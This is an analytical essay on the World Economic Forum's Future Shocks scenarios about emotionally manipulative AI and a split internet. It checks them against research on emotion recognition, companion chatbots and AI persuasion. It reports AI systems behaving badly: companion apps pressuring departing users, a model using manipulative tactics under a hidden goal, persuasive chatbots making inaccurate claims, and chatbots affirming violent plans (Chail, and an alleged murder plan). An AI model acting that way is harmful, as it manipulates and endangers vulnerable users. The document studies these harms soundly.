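# The World Economic Forum's Future Shocks on emotionally manipulative AI and a fractured web

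## The Future Shocks series and where each text appeared

The World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, publishes a yearly Global Risks Report. The 2018 and 2019 editions included a series called Future Shocks, with ten what-if scenarios a year, each about a page long. One of the 2019 scenarios, "Emotional Disruption", concerns software that reads human feelings and can be used to manipulate them. Two from 2018, "A Tangled Web" and "Walled Off", concern an internet that clogs up or splits apart. The 2020 edition returned to the danger of a split internet in a full chapter, "Wild Wide Web". All four texts predate the public's wide adoption of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video), which began in late 2022. They can therefore be tested against later events, although the form of the scenarios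 makes this harder than it looks.

### The report and its 2019 survey

The World Economic Forum produced *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019), the fourteenth edition, with the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh & McLennan and the insurer Zurich. Its academic advisers were the National University of Singapore, the Oxford Martin School and a risk centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

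The report is built around an opinion survey. Between 6 September and 22 October 2018, the Forum questioned people in its own networks, professional contacts of the report's advisory board, and members of the Institute of Risk Management. About 1,000 people take part in a typical year. In this round, 916 gave enough answers to count in the first part, and 885 in the part used for the main rankings. They scored thirty "global risks" from 1 to 5 on how likely each was to occur within ten years, and again on how much damage it would do to several countries or industries. The Forum then averaged each set of scores without weighting them by expertise. The sample was far from representative of the world's population. About 73% of respondents were men, 44% came from Europe and 19% from North America, and 19% gave technology as their field.

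The list of thirty risks also limited what respondents could express. It had no item for misinformation or for emotional manipulation by software. Artificial intelligence appeared only as an example under "adverse consequences of technological advances", alongside geo-engineering and synthetic biology, and that item did not reach the top ten for either likelihood or impact. Extreme weather ranked first for likelihood and weapons of mass destruction for impact. The closest item to a divided internet was a breakdown of critical information infrastructure, which the Forum defined in terms of outages.

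The Forum used Future Shocks to raise such worries in one-page vignettes, which contain no survey figures. The vignettes grew out of suggestions from individual contributors, the advisory board and an October 2018 workshop in Geneva.

### How a vignette works

The series began a year earlier, together with two others: Hindsight, which revisits risks from past editions, and Risk Reassessment, which prints essays by outside experts. The World Economic Forum called Future Shocks "a warning against complacency" in *The Global Risks Report 2018 Executive Summary* (2018). The idea comes from the study of complex systems. When many parts depend on one another, small changes can feed on themselves or cross a threshold, and one failure can set off the next, so a breakdown can come suddenly. The Oxford Martin School's *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018), a summary by one of the academic advisers,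 describes the scenarios as a prompt for world leaders to assess shocks that could upend their own plans.

The Forum introduces the texts with almost the same wording in both years: "These are not predictions. They are food for thought and action". It adds that some scenarios are more speculative than others, but does not say which.

The ten titles of 2019 were "Weather Wars" (cloud seeding as a source of tension between states), "Open Secrets" (quantum computers that break encryption), "City Limits" (a widening divide between cities and rural areas), "Against the Grain" (food supply as a weapon), "Digital Panopticon" (biometric surveillance), "Tapped Out" (big cities without water), "Contested Space" (conflict in low orbit), "Emotional Disruption" (software that detects feelings), "No Rights Left" (open breaches of human rights) and "Monetary Populism" (political attacks on central banks).

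"Weather Wars" follows the usual structure in about 200 words. It starts with a present trend. Cloud seeding is an old technique, but large-scale use is getting easier and cheaper, and climate change gives dry countries more reason to try it. The turning point comes when a neighbouring state accuses the seeders of stealing its rain or blames them for a drought. The text then describes the dangers. Seeding planes look like spy planes, someone might manipulate the weather to ruin a neighbour's harvest or military plans, and a state that tried more radical geo-engineering on its own could disrupt the climate. The last paragraph offers remedies, in this case openness about who is using which tools and why, and talks between bordering states.

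The vignette is hard to turn into a forecast because it gives no date or probability, only "might" and "could", and doesn't name the states. It also doesn't explain how a government would get from suspicion to a hostile act, or what might hold it back. Despite the title, no war breaks out in the text, and the subtitle mentions only "geopolitical tensions".

These gaps make the series hard to score later. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so if an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. A vignette gives no p, and without a date or a threshold, nobody can determine o either. "Weather Wars", for example, does not specify how many complaints about stolen rain would make it true.

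A vignette can still be checked in parts. Readers can ask whether the trend at the start continued, whether the mechanism in the middle works when researchers test it, and whether governments adopted the remedies. The answers can differ within a single page. Some of the texts are easier to check than others. "Open Secrets" is quite specific. It identifies public-key algorithms as the weak point and describes a thief who copies encrypted data now and waits for a quantum computer to open it. "Emotional Disruption" is harder to check because it phrases several of its worries as questions, which cannot turn out to be false.

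### Aid to thought, or a claim that cannot fail

Scenario planners would probably object to scoring at all. In Zurich Insurance Group's *Future scenarios* (2016), Angela Wilkinson, then the OECD's counsellor for strategic foresight and previously a scenario planner at Shell, argues that conventional risk management assumes the future can be known from past data, so it cannot cope with new kinds of disruption. Scenarios expose the "killer assumptions" in an organisation's plans. Her example is a biotech company whose ideas for new business kept returning to health care, its former parent's field. After working through scenarios, she reports, its staff identified several billion-dollar opportunities in other sectors.

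The case is reasonable, although it rests on a practitioner's own account and comes from the website of one of the Forum's partners. It also fits Future Shocks rather badly. Wilkinson recommends two to four scenarios of the same future, none of them all good or all bad, which the people concerned work through together. She says the exercise is "not like reading or writing a report". The Forum published a report with ten scenarios on ten different subjects, nearly all of them bleak. The report's 2016 edition, which set three alternative futures side by side, came closer to what she describes.

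The obvious complaint about the format is that it cannot fail. The Forum looks farsighted if the feared event happens, and if it doesn't, the Forum can reply that it never predicted the event or that the warning worked. Either reply may be honest, which is part of the difficulty. A fire drill isn't refuted by the absence of a fire either, but it can visibly go wrong, for instance when half the staff head for a locked door. The equivalent test for a scenario would be evidence that readers changed a plan because of it. The Forum asks its readers what they can do to prevent these shocks, but sets up no way to find out whether they did anything.

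The Forum revisits some of its earlier work in Hindsight chapters. The first, in 2018, returned to "digital wildfires", the Forum's 2013 name for something close to what people now call fake news. The 2019 chapter covered food security, civil society and infrastructure, and in it the Forum acknowledged that the 2017 edition had failed to discuss the growing role of conservative civil-society groups. But the editors choose which topics to revisit, and they trace how each risk developed without counting how often the Forum was right or wrong.

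The pandemic shows how much that choice can matter. In the preface to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021), Klaus Schwab and Saadia Zahidi recall that the 2006 edition warned of a "lethal flu" spread by travellers, and that the 2007 edition included a scenario in which "infodemics" made a pandemic worse. The Forum deserves credit for both, but the preface omits how survey respondents ranked the risk just before the pandemic. In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), published on 15 January, they ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. Respondents ranked them first for impact a year later, after the pandemic had arrived, although the Forum's reports had described the danger long before.

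### Where the five texts appeared

Five texts relate to emotional manipulation and a fractured web. The two oldest come from the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018*. "Digital Panopticon" is included because it lists affective computing (software that reads human emotions or predicts emotional responses) as a surveillance tool.

| Edition | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "A Tangled Web" | Low-level algorithms, or "AI weeds", multiply until they choke the internet |
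| 2018 | "Walled Off" | Governments break the internet into national or regional parts |
| 2019 | "Emotional Disruption" | AI that recognises and responds to emotions creates new ways to do harm |
| 2019 | "Digital Panopticon" | Biometric surveillance allows new forms of social control |
| 2020, chapter 5 | "Wild Wide Web" | Consequences of digital fragmentation |

The fractured web appears in the 2018 set of Future Shocks and in the 2020 chapter, but not in any of the ten vignettes of 2019. Two of the 2019 vignettes describe other threats to the internet. "Contested Space" mentions that collisions with orbital debris could disrupt connections, and "Open Secrets" imagines the loss of the encryption on which online trust depends.

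That chapter is a different kind of text, about a dozen pages long, which the Forum produced with its programmes on new technology and cybersecurity. Its subject is also wider than a divided network. The World Economic Forum's *Executive Summary* for that year lists unequal access to the internet, the lack of global rules for technology and weak cybersecurity alongside the possibility of a fragmented cyberspace.

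### What became of the series, and of the rankings

Future Shocks ran for two years before the 2020 edition dropped it, along with Hindsight and Risk Reassessment. In 2021 Hindsight returned as a chapter on responses to COVID-19, and a postscript on "frontier risks" revived an idea similar to Future Shocks, describing nine little-known shocks in one or two sentences each. In one, companies or governments use "mind-reading" technology to extract data from people's brains; in another, young protesters rise against elites while someone exploits AI-powered social media to spread disinformation; in a third, a virus escapes from melting permafrost. The postscript omits remedies, which had taken up roughly a quarter of each Future Shocks vignette. A footnote attributes the views to an expert group, the Global Future Council on Frontier Risks, and not to the Forum or its partners.

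The survey's 2021 list of 35 risks still had no separate item for misinformation or for AI. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the views of over 1,300 experts, includes both as separate items and ranks them high on most of its lists. The table gives their places, with those from the 2025 edition in brackets.

| Outlook in the 2026 edition | Misinformation and disinformation | Adverse outcomes of AI |
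|---|---|---|
| Current year | 5th | 8th (outside the top ten) |
| Two years, to 2028 | 2nd (1st) | 30th (31st) |
| Ten years, to 2036 | 4th (5th) | 5th (6th) |

Misinformation slipped a place on the two-year list only because geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of trade and finance as weapons, jumped from ninth to first. AI has hardly moved on that list. FM magazine's *Misinformation seen as a growing global risk* records a fall from 29th to 31st in the 2025 edition, and AI rose to 30th in 2026. Yet it climbs further than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year lists. The Forum suggests that respondents regard harm from AI as still distant, or as part of more current risks such as misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the two categories overlap, and a respondent worried about AI-made fake videos could have put that worry in either.

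Comparisons with 2019 need even more caution because respondents that year scored each risk's likelihood and impact separately, over ten years. The 2026 edition ranks risks by severity over two and ten years, and for the current year by the share of respondents who picked each one as most likely to set off a global crisis. The Forum warned in 2019 that its risks "may not be strictly comparable across years". A risk can also rise in the ranking because others fall, as several environmental risks did on the two-year list in 2026.

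All of these figures measure opinion rather than harm. The same is true of some of the evidence the World Economic Forum cites in its 2026 discussion of misinformation, such as a Reuters Institute survey in which 58% of respondents were concerned about telling truth from falsehood in online news. The survey is a good measure of public unease, but it does not show how many people were deceived by false stories or how the deception harmed them.

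## How software reads feelings and forms attachments

The argument of the vignette "Emotional Disruption" has four steps, although it does not set them out in order. Software detects what a person is feeling, predicts how that person will respond to a message or an image, adapts what it says or shows accordingly, and so changes how the person feels or acts. The World Economic Forum includes the first two steps in its definition of affective computing, then goes straight to possible results, such as an emotional equivalent of fake news.

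The Forum also suggests that "woebots" and similar tools could bring benefits by transforming emotional and psychological care. The word echoes Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose maker closed the app in 2025. But the Forum seems to have had sensors in mind more than conversation. It compares these tools to heart monitors and step counters, which measure the body, and in "Digital Panopticon" it lists affective computing alongside gait analysis and fingerprint sensors.

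Aengus Collins, the Forum's head of global risks, who wrote the 2019 report, discussed affective AI at a London event before that year's Davos meeting. Computer Weekly's *Davos* reports that he called it an area where society will need to understand future risks, and described machines that can recognise, respond to and manipulate emotions. The vignette's subtitle mentions only recognising and responding to emotions.

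### The four steps in "Affective Fallacy"

The Forum commissioned a short story from the Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan to accompany the vignettes. *Affective Fallacy* (Chen, 2019) follows Joyce, a villager who labels emotions for a dating app called Heart2Heart. She types an emotion and an intensity, such as "Sadness 5", for each face that appears on her screen, and the company uses these labels to train its software to detect emotions. One evening, hurrying to get to a date, Joyce marks a boy outside a monastery "Happiness 4", though he has tears on his eyelashes and is about to shave his head and leave the world behind.

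Heart2Heart puts the same kind of label next to its users' faces during calls. Joyce understands little of what her suitor, Simon, says, so she relies on the labels to judge his mood.

Simon turns out to be an avatar built to win Joyce's trust and sell her virtual goods. He represents prediction and adaptation. He starts by admiring her name and jewellery and tells her she is different from other girls. Joyce later learns that such avatars can be customised for each target.

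The last step, the change in feeling, comes on the night the couple plan to switch off their beauty filters. Joyce is excited, but the app labels her face "Hesitation 4" and then "Fear 6". When she protests, Simon answers that "machines don't lie" and blocks her. Joyce's AI supervisor blames hackers who want to upset millions of people at once, which doesn't fit well with the sales motive. The false labels are the story's best idea. They hurt Joyce as much as accurate ones could have, so a manipulator may not need good detection. At the end the supervisor offers Joyce a new job helping to create avatars that improve people's mental health, which are more or less the Forum's woebots.

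### What a face classifier learns

Joyce's mistake with the boy illustrates a real weakness of emotion recognition. To build a classifier, a developer collects images of faces, pays people to label them, and trains a model that gives each possible label a probability. For an image x that a worker labelled y, training typically adjusts the model to reduce −log p(y | x), which falls as the model gives y a higher probability. The formula doesn't include what the person in the picture felt, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the workers' judgements, including the wrong ones.

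Occasional labelling mistakes do limited harm because several workers can label the same image and the developer can take the majority answer. Mistakes that most workers share, such as taking a polite smile for happiness, do more harm because extra labels only reinforce them. Tests may also miss these mistakes, since developers often score the model against labels of the same kind. Suppose there are only two labels, workers judge the true feeling correctly 80% of the time, and the model matches the workers 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model identifies the true feeling in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, but its developer can still advertise 90% accuracy.

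A face may also not show what a person feels. People scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are embarrassed, and some show very little when they are afraid. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements alone are not a reliable guide to emotion. Context often helps more than a closer look at the face, as the monastery does in Chen's story.

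### Reading feelings from words

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually have better evidence because users tell them what happened and how they feel. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81% correct on five standard tests. People averaged 56% in the earlier studies that validated the tests. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test, then tried both the new and original questions on 467 people.

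Such scores are a weaker guide to how well models read users who hide what they feel. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items in English and Chinese, and every model did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. In English, GPT-5 scored 60% on apparent emotions and 32% on hidden ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on hidden emotions, at 38%. Newer models may well do better.

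One item shows why the scoring is difficult. A senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without explaining why, and the junior asks whether the senior has any specific suggestions. Most models chose "grievance", while the answer key has aversion or dissatisfaction. A human reader could reasonably hear both in the junior's question. The labelling problem remains with text, though it is smaller than with faces.

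Lv and colleagues also found that recognising emotions and talking about them well are partly separate skills. GPT-5 had the second-best English score on the recognition and reasoning items but came eighth of nine when the models' replies in emotional conversations were compared. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was sixth on those items and first in conversation. GPT-5 tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then list several solutions. When a wife described her husband coming home late and without a gift on their anniversary, the Chinese model Doubao focused on the detail that hurt her, which was that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife.

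### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Researchers can use companion chatbots, which people treat as a friend, partner or confidant, to test whether emotional language changes behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. The language model GPT-4o posed as a user on six popular apps, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company wrote such behaviour into its product or the model learned it from human dialogue.

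De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a farewell, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table gives the averages after the reply. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference from the neutral group divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

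| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Effect size for time | Effect size for messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| Pretended restraint: Jessie grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
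| A plea of need: "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The chatbot's plea that it needed the user, which seems designed to cause guilt, had the weakest effect, and participants' ratings gave no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept anyone talking. Curiosity explained much of the response when the chatbot hinted at something left unsaid, and anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative replies, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving.

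These effects are large, but even the most effective tactic kept people for under two minutes on average. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, so they may not have been in a hurry to leave. A company that used the tactics could also lose users. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app.

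### Attachment over weeks and months

Attachment takes longer to form than a 15-minute chat allows. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

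Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The cause is unclear, because heavy use might make people lonelier or lonely people might use chatbots more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have done without one.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial that varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend. They recruited 3,534 British adults, of whom 2,028 talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and 1,506 had a single conversation. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a "steering vector" v, a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour such as simulated emotion and signs of personal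 interest. They then added λv to those internal states. A positive λ makes the model warmer and a negative one makes it colder, so the researchers could test different doses of friendliness.

Participants found the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The effect on attachment was more lasting. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the friendlier models, and participants' wish for future AI companionship was nearly 6 points higher. Yet after four weeks Kirk and colleagues found no measurable difference in emotional or social health between the two groups.

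The researchers describe this as a gap between liking and wanting, a distinction from addiction research. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 given a friendly model instead of a cold one. This is the best causal evidence of attachment so far, but the effect is modest, at six points out of 100, and much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Attachment peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5 and fell at the highest level. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, so companies could still increase attachment by making their models somewhat warmer.

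Longer studies observe people's ordinary habits. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who engaged more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent less time with people reported lower wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives roughly −0.02, so a user one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would score about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower in wellbeing by this route, which is tiny. The study measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so it cannot establish which came first.

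*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. PsyPost reports that its researchers concluded that loneliness may lead people to chatbots and that chatbot use may then make them lonelier, though they urged caution because the analysis was exploratory. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who turn to AI companions for emotional support, a group that may need particular attention.

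### Evidence for the woebots

The Forum's hopeful prediction has some support, mostly from software with a narrow purpose. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 254 American and British adults. Some had one session with a chatbot that helped them reinterpret the end of a relationship, while the rest only filled in surveys. A week later, distress had fallen further in the chatbot group, with an effect size of 0.70 among those who completed the study. A smaller advantage seemed to persist after a month. Part of the benefit may have come from having something to do about the breakup, since the other group got no alternative treatment.

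*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial in which 486 students took part to test Flourish, the app that did not pressure departing users. Wellbeing and resilience improved, but depression, anxiety and stress did not. The students were not patients, so there may have been little illness to reduce, and the researchers could not rule out that simply engaging with an app produced some of the gains. These gains are useful for a wellness product but still some way from transforming psychological care.

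Studies disagree on whether chatbots ease loneliness. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human, and better than YouTube or video games. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students in which only those who texted another student became less lonely. A supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Both results could be right if the relief from a chatbot fades. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that their friendlier models improved people's mood right after a conversation but not their health over the month.

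Not every AI companion is especially addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists findings of harm, benefit and no effect, and attributes the differences to the users, the chatbot's design and how people use it.

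### Influence without a sensor

In the vignette, software first reads a person's feelings. The strongest effects measured so far come from conversation and require surprisingly little emotion detection. In the farewell experiment, everyone in a given group got the same sentence from Jessie, whatever their mood, so the software only had to detect that the user was leaving. Chatbots do respond to feelings that users put into words, so emotion detection still matters in longer conversations, but users supply most of the evidence themselves.

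Personalisation has also mattered less than the vignette suggests. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had only the current chat. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, and five days may be too short for a detailed memory to matter much.

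Kirk and colleagues found much the same over four weeks. Giving the model access to past conversations made participants see it as slightly more of a friend, but didn't affect how much they liked it or their health. Participants could also mistake friendliness for knowledge of them. Among those whose model had no memory of them, people with the friendlier versions rated it 13 points more personalised than people with the colder ones.

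## Persuasion, radicalisation and state control, and the proposed safeguards

"Emotional Disruption" also describes three harms to society. The World Economic Forum asks what the emotional equivalent of electoral interference would be. It warns that machine learning could find people who are open to radicalisation, and that oppressive governments could use affective computing to control people or "whip up angry divisions". All three dangers are supposed to come from software that knows what its target feels. Researchers have tested that idea most thoroughly in political persuasion, where much of the evidence points instead to the number of factual claims a chatbot can supply.

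### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added to its effect.

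| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it, in points | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Personalisation used participants' initial opinions and, in some versions, details such as age, gender and party. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two psychological strategies: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

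Telling chatbots to use information made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with a study average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A user would therefore see roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one. The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

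The best-known evidence for tailoring is Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after a debate were 81.2% higher than with a human debater. Because this compares GPT-4 with people, it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. A preprint of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports a 21.3% advantage for GPT-4 without the personal information, though that difference could be chance. Personalisation probably helped, but with 150 debates per condition it is hard to say how much. The personal information was demographic, so the study did not test emotional targeting.

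Newer work mostly supports the explanation based on volume. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. But a word limit leaves less room for stories and sympathy as well as facts, so the result doesn't prove that facts alone made the difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) further complicates the explanation. Across 4,790 conversations, calls to action were strongly linked with larger changes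 of opinion, but explicit sources and numbers were not.

Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive chat raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points over a neutral one. Supplying information was the weakest of eight strategies, at 16.2 points, although it was among the best at changing attitudes. A mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points, and an emotional strategy fell in between. The chats mainly influenced people who already sympathised with the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more from using chatbots to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents, though voting takes more effort than signing an online petition.

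The evidence on openly manipulative appeals is mixed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies used manipulative tactics when the researchers asked for them, and 8.8% did when they gave it only a hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views more than a set of printed arguments did, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and disparaging another group with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

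*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the vignette's mechanism, but it had only 24 participants. They wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received these measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot that used it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the one without. Across the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% without.

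This is the best support for the Forum's idea, but it doesn't establish what caused the effect. The comparison chatbot had neither the measurements nor the instructions. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions, so it may just have sounded more certain. False readings might have worked just as well, as the false labels do in Chen's story, but Wei and colleagues did not test them.

Emotional targeting may make chatbots more persuasive, but they can already persuade without it. It is harder to tell how much this matters in an election. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in *Nature* in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes. But the experiments did not measure actual votes, and their participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign would have to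 get voters to start the conversation and stay in it.

### Finding the susceptible

In the vignette's radicalisation example, machine learning identifies "emotionally receptive individuals" and the triggers that might push them towards violence. Such people are rare, which makes them hard to find even with an excellent test. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are susceptible, and that a test is right 99% of the time about both the susceptible and everyone else. It correctly flags 99 of the 100, but also wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Of the 10,098 people flagged, just under 1% are susceptible.

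A police force would have to investigate about 102 flagged people to find one who is susceptible, and each mistake would waste officers' time and intrude on an innocent person's life. A recruiter could message all 10,098 and ignore the 9,999 who don't respond. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, where p is the probability that the flag is right, B is the benefit of acting on a correct flag and C is the loss from acting on a wrong one. Here p is 0.0098, so B must be more than 101 times C. A recruiter can easily meet that condition when they lose almost nothing by sending a message. The police would find it much harder to meet, especially since most susceptible people may never commit a crime.

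The recruiter's mistakes carry some risk, because any of the 9,999 could report the message. But if messages take so little effort to send, a recruiter could also skip the test, post in public and wait for receptive people to reply. The test would help recruiters most when they need to stay hidden or when each approach takes a lot of work. Chatbots reduce that work, so they may make the emotional search that worried the Forum less necessary.

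### Chatbots and violence

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika. The Journal (2023) reports that when he told Sarai his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise".

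In his *Sentencing Remarks* (2023), Mr Justice Hilliard found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November and did not join Replika until 2 December, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. But it reassured him when he asked about acting sooner than planned, and one psychiatrist thought that his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Chail expected to be united with Sarai after death, but the chatbot had told him that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted that he gave up his plan when he remembered this. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in hospital.

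Sarai affirmed what Chail told it, including contradictory things, and promoted no cause of its own. A recruiting system would have to choose its targets, approach them first and keep steering them towards one goal. Later cases also look more like affirmation or assistance than recruitment. Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 reports that a Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reviewed the messages and alerted the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had described the plan in detail, which gave the company much better evidence than a guess about his mood.

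Other cases rest on allegations so far. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" to kill him. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* cites a Montreal teenager whom police suspect of planning a school attack out of extremist beliefs, and who they allege may have used AI to plan it. Neither account describes software picking out a receptive stranger and recruiting them. Refusals and human review can help when a user brings a violent plan to a chatbot, but they would do little against a recruiter who runs an open model without safeguards.

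### Emotion recognition in government hands

The evidence that governments use technology to read people's emotions is patchy. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The same year the free-expression group Article 19 found Chinese companies marketing emotion recognition for policing and schools. This shows there is a market for the technology, but marketing is weak evidence of how widely officials use it or whether it works.

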